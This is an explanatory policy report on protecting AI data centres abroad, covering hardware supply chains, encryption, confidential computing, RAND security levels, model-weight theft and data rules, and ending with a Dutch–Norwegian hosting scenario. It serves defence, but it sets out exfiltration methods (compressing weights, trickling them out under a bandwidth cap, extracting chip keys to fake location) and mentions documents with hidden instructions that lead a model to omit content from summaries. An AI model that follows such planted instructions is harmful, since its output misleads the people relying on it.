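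American sanctions undermined the centre in a way nobody had planned for. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on a US trade blacklist, so after May 2020 Huawei could not legally send it some of the designs and software it needed to inspect. Moving the centre into a separate company that November solved this problem, but not the problem of inspecting Huawei's replacement chips. The NCSC expected Huawei to use new and untested tools if it made chips without American technology, and doubted that the centre could hire enough specialists to examine them.

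An AI data centre would be harder to inspect in this way because it combines products from dozens of companies, many of which update them every year. An inspection centre for each supplier is unrealistic, but a smaller team could examine the firmware of the parts with the most access, such as the management controllers in servers.

### Encryption with customer-held keys

Inspection is meant to establish that a supplier's product is harmless, whereas encryption protects data even if the product is harmful, provided the supplier never gets the key.

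In the safest arrangement, the customer creates a key on its own premises, usually inside a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. The customer encrypts each file before sending it to the cloud and decrypts it only after retrieving it. The cloud company's administrators therefore can't read the files, and an American court order would produce only encrypted data. The company can still see who stores how much and when.

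Encrypting data with a key that the cloud provider never holds works well for archives and backups, but the cloud can do little else with data it can't decrypt. Many customers therefore keep the key on their own server and let the cloud request it whenever it has to process a file. The customer can log or refuse these requests, but while the cloud is working on a file, the decrypted contents are in its memory, where an administrator may be able to copy them. A ministry that asks a hosted AI model to summarise a document normally has to reveal the text to the company that runs the model. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for large models.

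Cloud companies also sell "customer-managed keys", which can offer much weaker protection. The customer decides when to replace or delete a key, but the cloud company stores it on its own machines. Such a key helps against a thief who steals a disk, but much less against an order to the cloud company.

Customers who hold their own keys still have to trust whoever made the encryption device and its software, as the Crypto AG case showed. Encryption also doesn't keep a service running. A cloud company can delete files it can't read, and a customer who loses the only copy of a key also loses the data.

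### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect data during processing, and remote attestation lets a distant customer check that the protection is switched on. They work together roughly as follows:

1. The chip's maker gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate that shows the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The cloud company starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with another key, which never leaves the processor.
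3. The processor calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software it was calculated from. It does this for its firmware and the software it has loaded, and signs the result. An AI accelerator produces a signed report of its own.
4. The customer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends its data, or the key to it, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.

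An administrator who copies the machine's memory from outside, or a hacker who has taken over the server's management controller, should then get only scrambled data. The cloud company can still see how much data goes in and out, and it can switch the machine off. Attestation also can't protect customers from flaws in their own program. If the program leaks data, the processor will still report that it is running the program they chose.

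The same method could help governments that don't trust each other. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country could test another's AI model on a protected machine that runs only code both countries have approved. The tester would not see the weights, and the owner would not see the tests. Fingerprints could also show whether the tested model was the one in use.

Confidential computing moves trust from the company that runs the machine to the companies that made its chips. For AI, these are usually AMD or Intel for the main processor and Nvidia for the accelerator. The chipmakers write and sign the firmware that enforces the protection, so malicious firmware with the maker's signature could pass the check that the machine is running approved firmware. "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that does not appear in a program's source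 code, so reviewing the firmware's source code would not rule one out.

The change still helps because AMD doesn't run Microsoft's data centres, so a spy who has recruited a Microsoft administrator would also need AMD's help or a flaw in its product. This protects a Danish hospital much better against a rogue employee or a hacker than against the US government, which can give orders to both companies. Switching to a European cloud company would not change that if it used the same chips.

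Confidential computing is also weaker against attackers with physical access to the server. Research published in 2025 and 2026 showed that such attackers can defeat some of its protections and, in some cases, forge the signed reports that customers rely on. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and that customers should rely on the security of the building.

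Confidential computing is a reasonable safeguard if the customer trusts the cloud company and fears only its remote staff or other customers, but it protects poorly against the company that owns the building or the one that assembled the server, because both can open the machine. A government that relies on it to accept servers from an untrusted maker would therefore need to inspect the machines on arrival and control who gets near them afterwards.

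### Open hardware designs

If a chip's design is public, anyone can look for hidden functions in it, and a customer can ask another factory to make it. The best-known open standard is RISC-V, which defines the basic instructions that a processor carries out. The word "open" can mislead buyers, because a company may use the standard in a processor whose design it keeps secret. OpenTitan, a project Google helped start, goes further by publishing the full logic design of a security chip that checks a computer's firmware when the computer boots.

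Buyers can't tell from an open design whether the factory followed it. Researchers hid a backdoor in the Ibex processor by swapping cells, even though its design is open. Also, no open design for an AI accelerator comes close to Nvidia's best, so open hardware can't yet replace the chips that allies depend on most.

Open firmware is more useful in the short term. OpenBMC, a project supported by several large technology companies, provides open-source firmware for servers' management controllers, which are among the parts with the most control over the machine. If the hardware accepts firmware signed by its owner, a data-centre company can compile OpenBMC itself and replace the server maker's code. The company then becomes responsible for fixing flaws in the firmware.

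### Clouds without an outside connection

An isolated cloud runs a cloud company's software on machines in the customer's building, with no connection to the internet or the supplier. The customer's staff, or contractors with security clearances, operate it and bring in updates by hand after testing them. In November 2025, NATO's communications agency announced that it would buy such a system from Google.

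Isolation protects against more threats than encryption does. The supplier can't close the account from abroad, and a hidden program can't communicate with its makers, so the NSA's router implants would have been useless in an isolated building. AI models can also run in isolation. In 2024, Microsoft installed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. A foreign ministry with a model installed this way could have kept using it during an order like the one that shut down Fable 5, unless the ministry's contract required it to stop.

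Malicious code can still get into an isolated cloud with an update. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, entered a plant with no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. It needed no further instructions because its makers had programmed it to look for particular equipment. Isolated clouds are also expensive and fall behind, because updates arrive late and the customer has to find its own skilled staff.

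That trade-off makes sense for intelligence files or the control systems of a power grid, but much less for a tax office that has to exchange data with millions of people every day.

### Location checks on exported chips

The safeguards described so far protect a customer from its supplier. The US government also worries about what customers do with American chips, and location checks are a safeguard for the exporting country.

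*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should know where high-end AI chips are, much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. It proposes monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and having chips help report their own location. It treats adding this function through a firmware upgrade as a manageable technical task, and enforcing export controls as harder political work. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

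Scher and Thiergart describe a way to locate a chip without satellite navigation. Servers in known places send the chip a message and measure how long its signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take four milliseconds there and back, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area down, but only roughly, which gives the owner some privacy.

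A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Dubai unless the smuggler extracts its secret key. He could then put the key in another device in Dubai, which would answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem and expect chips to need better protection against tampering.

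China saw the same function as a threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market, and the US government had just agreed to let the company sell it there again. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later it argued publicly that building in backdoors or kill switches would help hackers.

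China had a commercial motive for raising doubts, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But its argument was much the same as the American case against Huawei. Anyone who accepts this reasoning about Chinese suppliers can't dismiss it when China applies it to American ones, even if American companies have better protection in court.

A law could require chips to report their location but forbid firmware that can shut them down, which is much more dangerous. But a buyer can't easily confirm that the firmware does only what the law allows, or that the next version will. In December 2025 Nvidia described monitoring software that could help show where chips are, and stressed that customers would choose whether to install it. Having that choice may reassure honest buyers, but smugglers would not install the software. A compulsory check built into the chip would be better at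 catching smugglers, but foreign buyers have the most reason to fear it.

Physical inspection avoids some of this conflict. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspections could start immediately, whereas secure location checks would probably need better chips. The buyer has to let foreign inspectors into the building, but it doesn't have to accept a new function in its machines. For a partner such as the UAE, with a few very large sites, inspection seems the better choice. It would be much less practical for thousands of small customers.

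### Combining the safeguards

Safeguards can replace exclusion when a product handles only encrypted data, the customer decides when to install updates and another supplier could take over. Many optical transceivers meet the first two conditions, but other suppliers could not yet replace them. Safeguards are a poor replacement when the supplier has constant remote access to the core of a network or to the management system of a data centre. The customer would then have to understand and check everything the supplier's engineers did, which Microsoft's digital escorts could not do.

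| Measure | Spying | Sabotage | Withdrawal of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Ends the supplier's own access, but not hacking through other products | Ends the supplier's own access once the old equipment is gone | Ends dependence on that supplier, but increases it on the others |
| Inspection | Finds ordinary flaws but can miss a careful backdoor | Same, and every update needs a new check | No protection |
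| Several suppliers | Little protection, and more products to attack | Limits how much fails at once | Good protection if the others have spare capacity |
| Limits on placement | Good protection while sensitive functions stay separate | Protects the core, but the edge can still fail | Limits how much fails at once |
| Customer-held keys | Strong for stored data, little during processing | Can reveal altered data but can't prevent deletion | No protection |
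| Confidential computing with attestation | Good against remote staff, weaker against physical access | Reveals altered software but can't keep the machine running | No protection |
| Open designs | Make hidden functions easier to find, but the factory could still add one | Same | Let another company make or maintain the product |
| Isolated cloud | Strong, unless someone carries data out | Blocks remote commands, but not malicious updates | Keeps running at first, then becomes outdated |
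| Chip location checks | No protection for the buyer, and they reveal where its chips are | No protection for the buyer, and a possible new way in | No protection for the buyer, and a risk if they allow remote shutdown |

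## How can model weights and data be protected in a data centre abroad?

An American company that runs its best model in a data centre in Norway or the United Arab Emirates could lose the model's weights, and its users could lose their data. Weights and data need different protection, mainly because weights are large and the most sensitive documents are often small.

### Why weights are worth stealing

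A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive the size of a bank card. But they are expensive to produce. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

A thief who has a model's weights does not need to train the model. According to RAND, the thief needs only enough computing power to run it and a description of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that many of a model's safeguards are part of its weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

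Nobody can recall model weights once copies are circulating. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer leaked a model from the French developer Mistral. Both leaks came through people the developer had trusted, and a company that puts its weights in a partner's data centre takes a similar risk.

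The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a theft is easy to overlook. Hardware theft is easier to notice. Experts quoted in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) estimate that thieves have taken more than $100 million of AI data-centre components since June 2026. Encryption can keep a thief from using the weights on a stolen drive, provided the key was kept elsewhere.

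### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of this problem use terms from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to seizing the building by military force, and defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

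| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second proof of identity, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people |
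| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, hardware only from extremely reliable makers |

How hard a leading state attacks depends on how much it wants the weights. RAND matches SL4 to operations that such a state can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 to the few it cares about most. The best American models would be natural targets for those few, so SL5 is the level to aim for if the worry is a determined effort by China.

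The levels rest on expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, others that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power for such operations on their own soil. When a data centre is abroad, the host government can send in police or order local staff to open the doors. The same locks and software therefore protect weights better in a country where a court would stop an unlawful search.

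### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

No leading AI company is publicly known to claim that it meets SL4 or SL5. Anthropic has published the most detail about its own protection. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures to protect weights against non-state attackers, including controls on outgoing traffic and two-person approval. This standard, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, is somewhat narrower than RAND's SL3. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state has recruited or coerced, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

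Anthropic argued that ASL-3 mainly addresses the danger of many people using a model without safeguards to make weapons, and that the few employees able to steal the weights barely affect that danger. This may be right about weapons, but those employees are the main concern for a government worried about espionage.

Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the world's few leading weapons specialists or automate AI research. The company does not promise to reach that level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's argument that such a promise might make it fall behind less careful competitors, which would also be bad for safety.

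In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built a prototype to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototype did not focus on comparable physical security, but the company added goals for the physical security of its data centres that month. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models most worth stealing could exist before those improvements are complete.

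Less is public about the other companies. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework also used RAND's levels to recommend protection for models with dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have promised to protect weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

Governments have mostly asked for plans and reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A legal framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June 2026 would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. That seems a better rule,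 because a spy who steals weights may use them quietly for years.

The most detailed plan for resisting a leading state comes from the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on the parts that take longest, such as buildings and chips. Nevo proposes a national American effort with the same goal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

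### Fewer copies, and fewer people near them

Every copy of the weights gives attackers another target, so the simplest measure is to keep fewer copies. RAND recommends that developers store weights only on servers by SL2. From SL3, staff would work with the weights only through software that lets them run or test a model without copying it. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

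The SL5 draft requires model weights to be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only reviewed and signed software. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and enclaves may not be directly connected to each other by a network, so someone has to carry an encrypted disk to move large amounts of data between them. Training one model across data centres in several countries might therefore be impossible, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly. Running a finished model abroad is much easier, since the host site needs only one copy and users receive only answers.

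Requiring several people to approve access to the weights protects against a single employee who has been bribed or blackmailed. A system can enforce this by splitting a key in two, so that neither holder can unlock the weights alone. The SL5 draft requires at least one holder to come from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. For a data centre abroad, one holder should probably also live outside the host country, because the host's police could put pressure on both if both lived there.

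Vetting is meant to keep out people whom a foreign service has recruited or could recruit. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper checks and closer monitoring in the higher ones. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. A technician from the server's maker would need a constant escort. Escorts achieve little if they don't understand the work, as Microsoft's digital escorts showed. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. For an American company abroad, the host government may be both the best source of information about local staff and the government the company fears will recruit them.

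The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a low number unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers query a model but not copy its weights makes this disagreement easier to settle, because it greatly reduces the danger each researcher poses.

### Encryption while the model runs

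Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to hide the decrypted weights from the machine's operator. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it was an important next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for everyday use.

In the SL5 draft, weights stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, which decrypts them only after blocking the rest of the server from its memory. Current chips don't fully do this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor. An attacker might also get the weights out by combining several permitted operations, even if each looks harmless alone. *AI Security Priorities* likewise describes today's protected areas as insufficient for some highly sensitive national security uses.

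Confidential computing is weak against physical attack, and this matters more abroad than at home because somebody else owns the building. Encrypting data while it is in use is still worthwhile, because an attacker then has to tamper with a machine in a room with guards and cameras instead of copying a file from an office.

The owner can strengthen this protection by keeping the key at home and sending it only to machines that pass a remote check. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, ties weights to approved hardware. However, its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). If a partnership ends, the owner can refuse to send the key again. The same arrangement gives the owner a kill switch, which hosts have good reason to worry about after Washington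 shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Components from purchase to disposal

Someone who alters a chip or a network card before it arrives may be able to get around every other measure. The SL5 draft therefore asks companies to assess their suppliers continuously, to impose the same security terms on subcontractors, and to avoid relying on one source for critical parts where they can. Traffic between buildings would have to be encrypted twice, by devices from two different makers, so that a backdoor in one doesn't expose it.

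When accelerators arrive, the company would test a sample to check that they block access to their memory and refuse unsigned software. Technicians would also inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, for instance with X-rays. Sampling works well for detecting a fault in a whole batch, but poorly for detecting a spy's changes to a few devices. If a spy had altered 10 of 10,000 accelerators, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

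The checks continue while the machines are in use and when they are thrown away. Sensors can detect that someone has opened a chip's casing and make the chip erase the secrets stored on it. Failed drives should stay in the building until staff destroy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would take years, so a government that wants a secure site in 2029 can't wait until 2028 to choose its suppliers.

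### A cap on outgoing traffic

Model weights are so large that a data centre can also protect them by limiting how fast data can leave. A trillion weights at one byte each are 8 trillion bits. A thief could send them out in 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, before most security teams could respond, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. A physical device on the data centre's only outgoing line can enforce the slower speed even if hackers take over the servers behind it.

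The table shows the downside of this protection. The figures are based on about six bytes per English word and exclude the extra data that networks add.

| Speed of the outgoing line | Time to send all the weights | Time if the thief shrinks them to a quarter | Text the line can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 20 seconds | About 2 billion words a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 6 hours | About 2 million words a second |
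| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | About 20,000 words a second |

A thief could well compress the model weights before sending them out of the data centre. Companies compress models so that they run quickly, but a thief can accept very slow decompression in return for a smaller file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that this allows much smaller copies, which the thief can later train a little to recover lost performance. The cap on data leaving the data centre should therefore be based on the size of the smallest useful copy.

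A line speed of 1 megabit a second could be enough for a ministry. If each answer appears at 50 words a second, the line could carry 400 answers at once. A public service with millions of users would need a much faster line, and a model that produces video would need one faster still. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about caps on line speed: some thought them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups may be right, because the speed needed depends on what the model is used for. The SL5 draft says that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. It suggests saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer.

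A bandwidth cap gives defenders more time to notice a theft. A thief who used only a tenth of the 1-megabit line, to stay hidden among the model's ordinary answers, would need about two and a half years to copy the model, which might not be worth stealing by then. But if nobody examines the traffic, the thief will eventually get the whole model.

Low bandwidth limits on outside connections can also reassure a government that exports chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an outside connection that can carry text but is too slow for the chips to join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors could check this without seeing any of the host's software.

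Several threats remain even with a perfect cap:

- **Theft by hand:** someone can carry out a drive, so the building needs searches and guards as well.
- **Distillation:** a competitor can train a new model on the answers to a great many questions. American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The answers leave as ordinary traffic, so the developer has to look for suspicious patterns of questions instead.
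- **Stolen know-how:** an engineer can explain a training method in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five further levels for protecting such knowledge, matched to the same classes of attacker.
- **Altered weights:** an attacker who changes the model doesn't need to send anything out. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers really come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal a swap.

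### Why data needs separate rules

A bandwidth cap that protects weights does almost nothing to protect documents. A secret report of 10,000 words takes up about 60 kilobytes as plain text, and a line of 1 megabit a second would send it in half a second. Protecting data therefore requires limiting what data enters the building, who can read it there and how long it stays.

Training data is the easiest part to keep at home. A government can train or adapt a model in its own data centre and send only the finished weights abroad. But weights trained on secret files should be treated as secret too, so it is often better not to train on such files. The government can instead keep them in a separate store and use software to give the model only the passages it needs for each question. This also lets the government control which files each user can access and withdraw a file later.

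User queries are harder to keep away from the host, because the model has to process them. An office can remove names and case numbers before sending a query and require the provider to delete it after answering, but customers have trouble checking that the provider does so. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, report that several companies broke promises to store no customer data, and that the AI marketplace OpenRouter removed 125 such offers. They also list a breach at the model-hosting company Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. A promise to delete queries should therefore come with a right to inspect the machines, or with a design that never writes queries to disk.

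Rules on data location need to cover backups, activity logs and error reports, which can contain the same text as the main database. A provider may send them to another country without thinking of them as customer data. The rules also need to cover remote support, because an engineer who logs in from a third country can read a file without moving it. A contract should name the countries support staff may work from, let the customer open and record each session, and require customers' text to be removed from error reports before engineers see them.

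Classified documents should go only to machines that no other customer uses, on an isolated network that security authorities in both countries have approved. Even on an isolated network, a document from outside can contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the model, for example by telling it to leave something out of a summary. The SL5 draft proposes holding all outside data in a separate area for automatic checks, with people reviewing what the checks flag, but it admits that no known method reliably catches a skilled attacker's work.

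### Open weights and private data

RAND sees no value in protecting individual copies of a published model, because anyone can download the weights. A country that uses such a model abroad does not need the traffic cap and split keys to protect the weights, which makes many more sites acceptable.

Running a downloaded model on rented machines does not make users' data any less exposed. If a Danish hospital runs such a model on machines rented in another country, the operator of those machines may be able to read the patient records, whoever trained the model. The hospital can avoid this only by running the model on its own machines. The American agency NTIA sees the privacy of local use as an advantage for fields such as health care and finance, but notes that it also makes misuse harder to monitor. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says that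 privacy and control are among the main reasons businesses choose open weights, and finds that many organisations neglect the risks that come with them.

If the hospital trains a downloaded open model further on its own records, the new version may contain patients' details and needs the same protection as a closed model. Even if the hospital doesn't train the model further, it needs to check that nobody has altered its copy, which it can do by comparing the copy's fingerprint with the one the developer published.

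### A Dutch decision about a Norwegian data centre

Suppose the Netherlands doesn't have enough spare electricity for a new AI data centre and considers renting one in Norway, a NATO ally with plenty of hydropower. A Norwegian company owns the building. The Dutch government has five things it might put there.

| What it might place in Norway | Decision | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model that answers questions about public rules | Yes | Ordinary contract, fingerprint check, quick deletion of queries |
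| Encrypted backups of state databases | Yes | The key never leaves the Netherlands, and another copy exists elsewhere |
| An open-weight model that summarises patient records | Yes, with safeguards | Names removed first, confidential computing, no support from third countries |
| A leading American model for ministries | Only if its developer agrees | Traffic cap, approval by two people, vetted staff, Dutch control of stored queries |
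| A model trained on intelligence reports | No | It stays on an accredited network at home |

The intelligence model stays in the Netherlands even though Norway is a close ally. If other countries' reports went into its training, those countries would all have to agree before the Dutch could move it. The cost of keeping it in the Netherlands is also modest, because a model for a few hundred analysts needs far fewer machines than one for the whole government.

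The American model is the hardest case. Its developer wants to examine queries for signs of distillation or misuse, but the Dutch don't want an American company to read their ministries' questions. They could agree to run automatic filters inside the Norwegian building and have Dutch officials investigate what the filters flag. The developer would receive only totals and descriptions of serious cases. It would also want to hold the key to its weights, and the US government could then order it to withhold the key. The Dutch can't remove that risk by contract, so they would also need an open-weight model at home as a fallback.

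To protect its data from Norway's own legal powers, the Netherlands needs an agreement with the Norwegian government. There is a precedent from 2017, when Estonia arranged to keep copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, in rooms that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonian permission. A similar treaty would give the Dutch legal grounds to object to a Norwegian search warrant. It would not physically stop anyone from entering, so the Netherlands should offer such a treaty only to a country whose courts it trusts, and still encrypt everything.

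If relations with Norway broke down, the Dutch and the American developer could stop releasing their keys, and the encrypted disks would be of little use to whoever took them. Weights and queries already in the machines' memory would stay at risk until somebody cut the power. The treaty should therefore let Dutch staff in the building switch the machines off without asking anyone.
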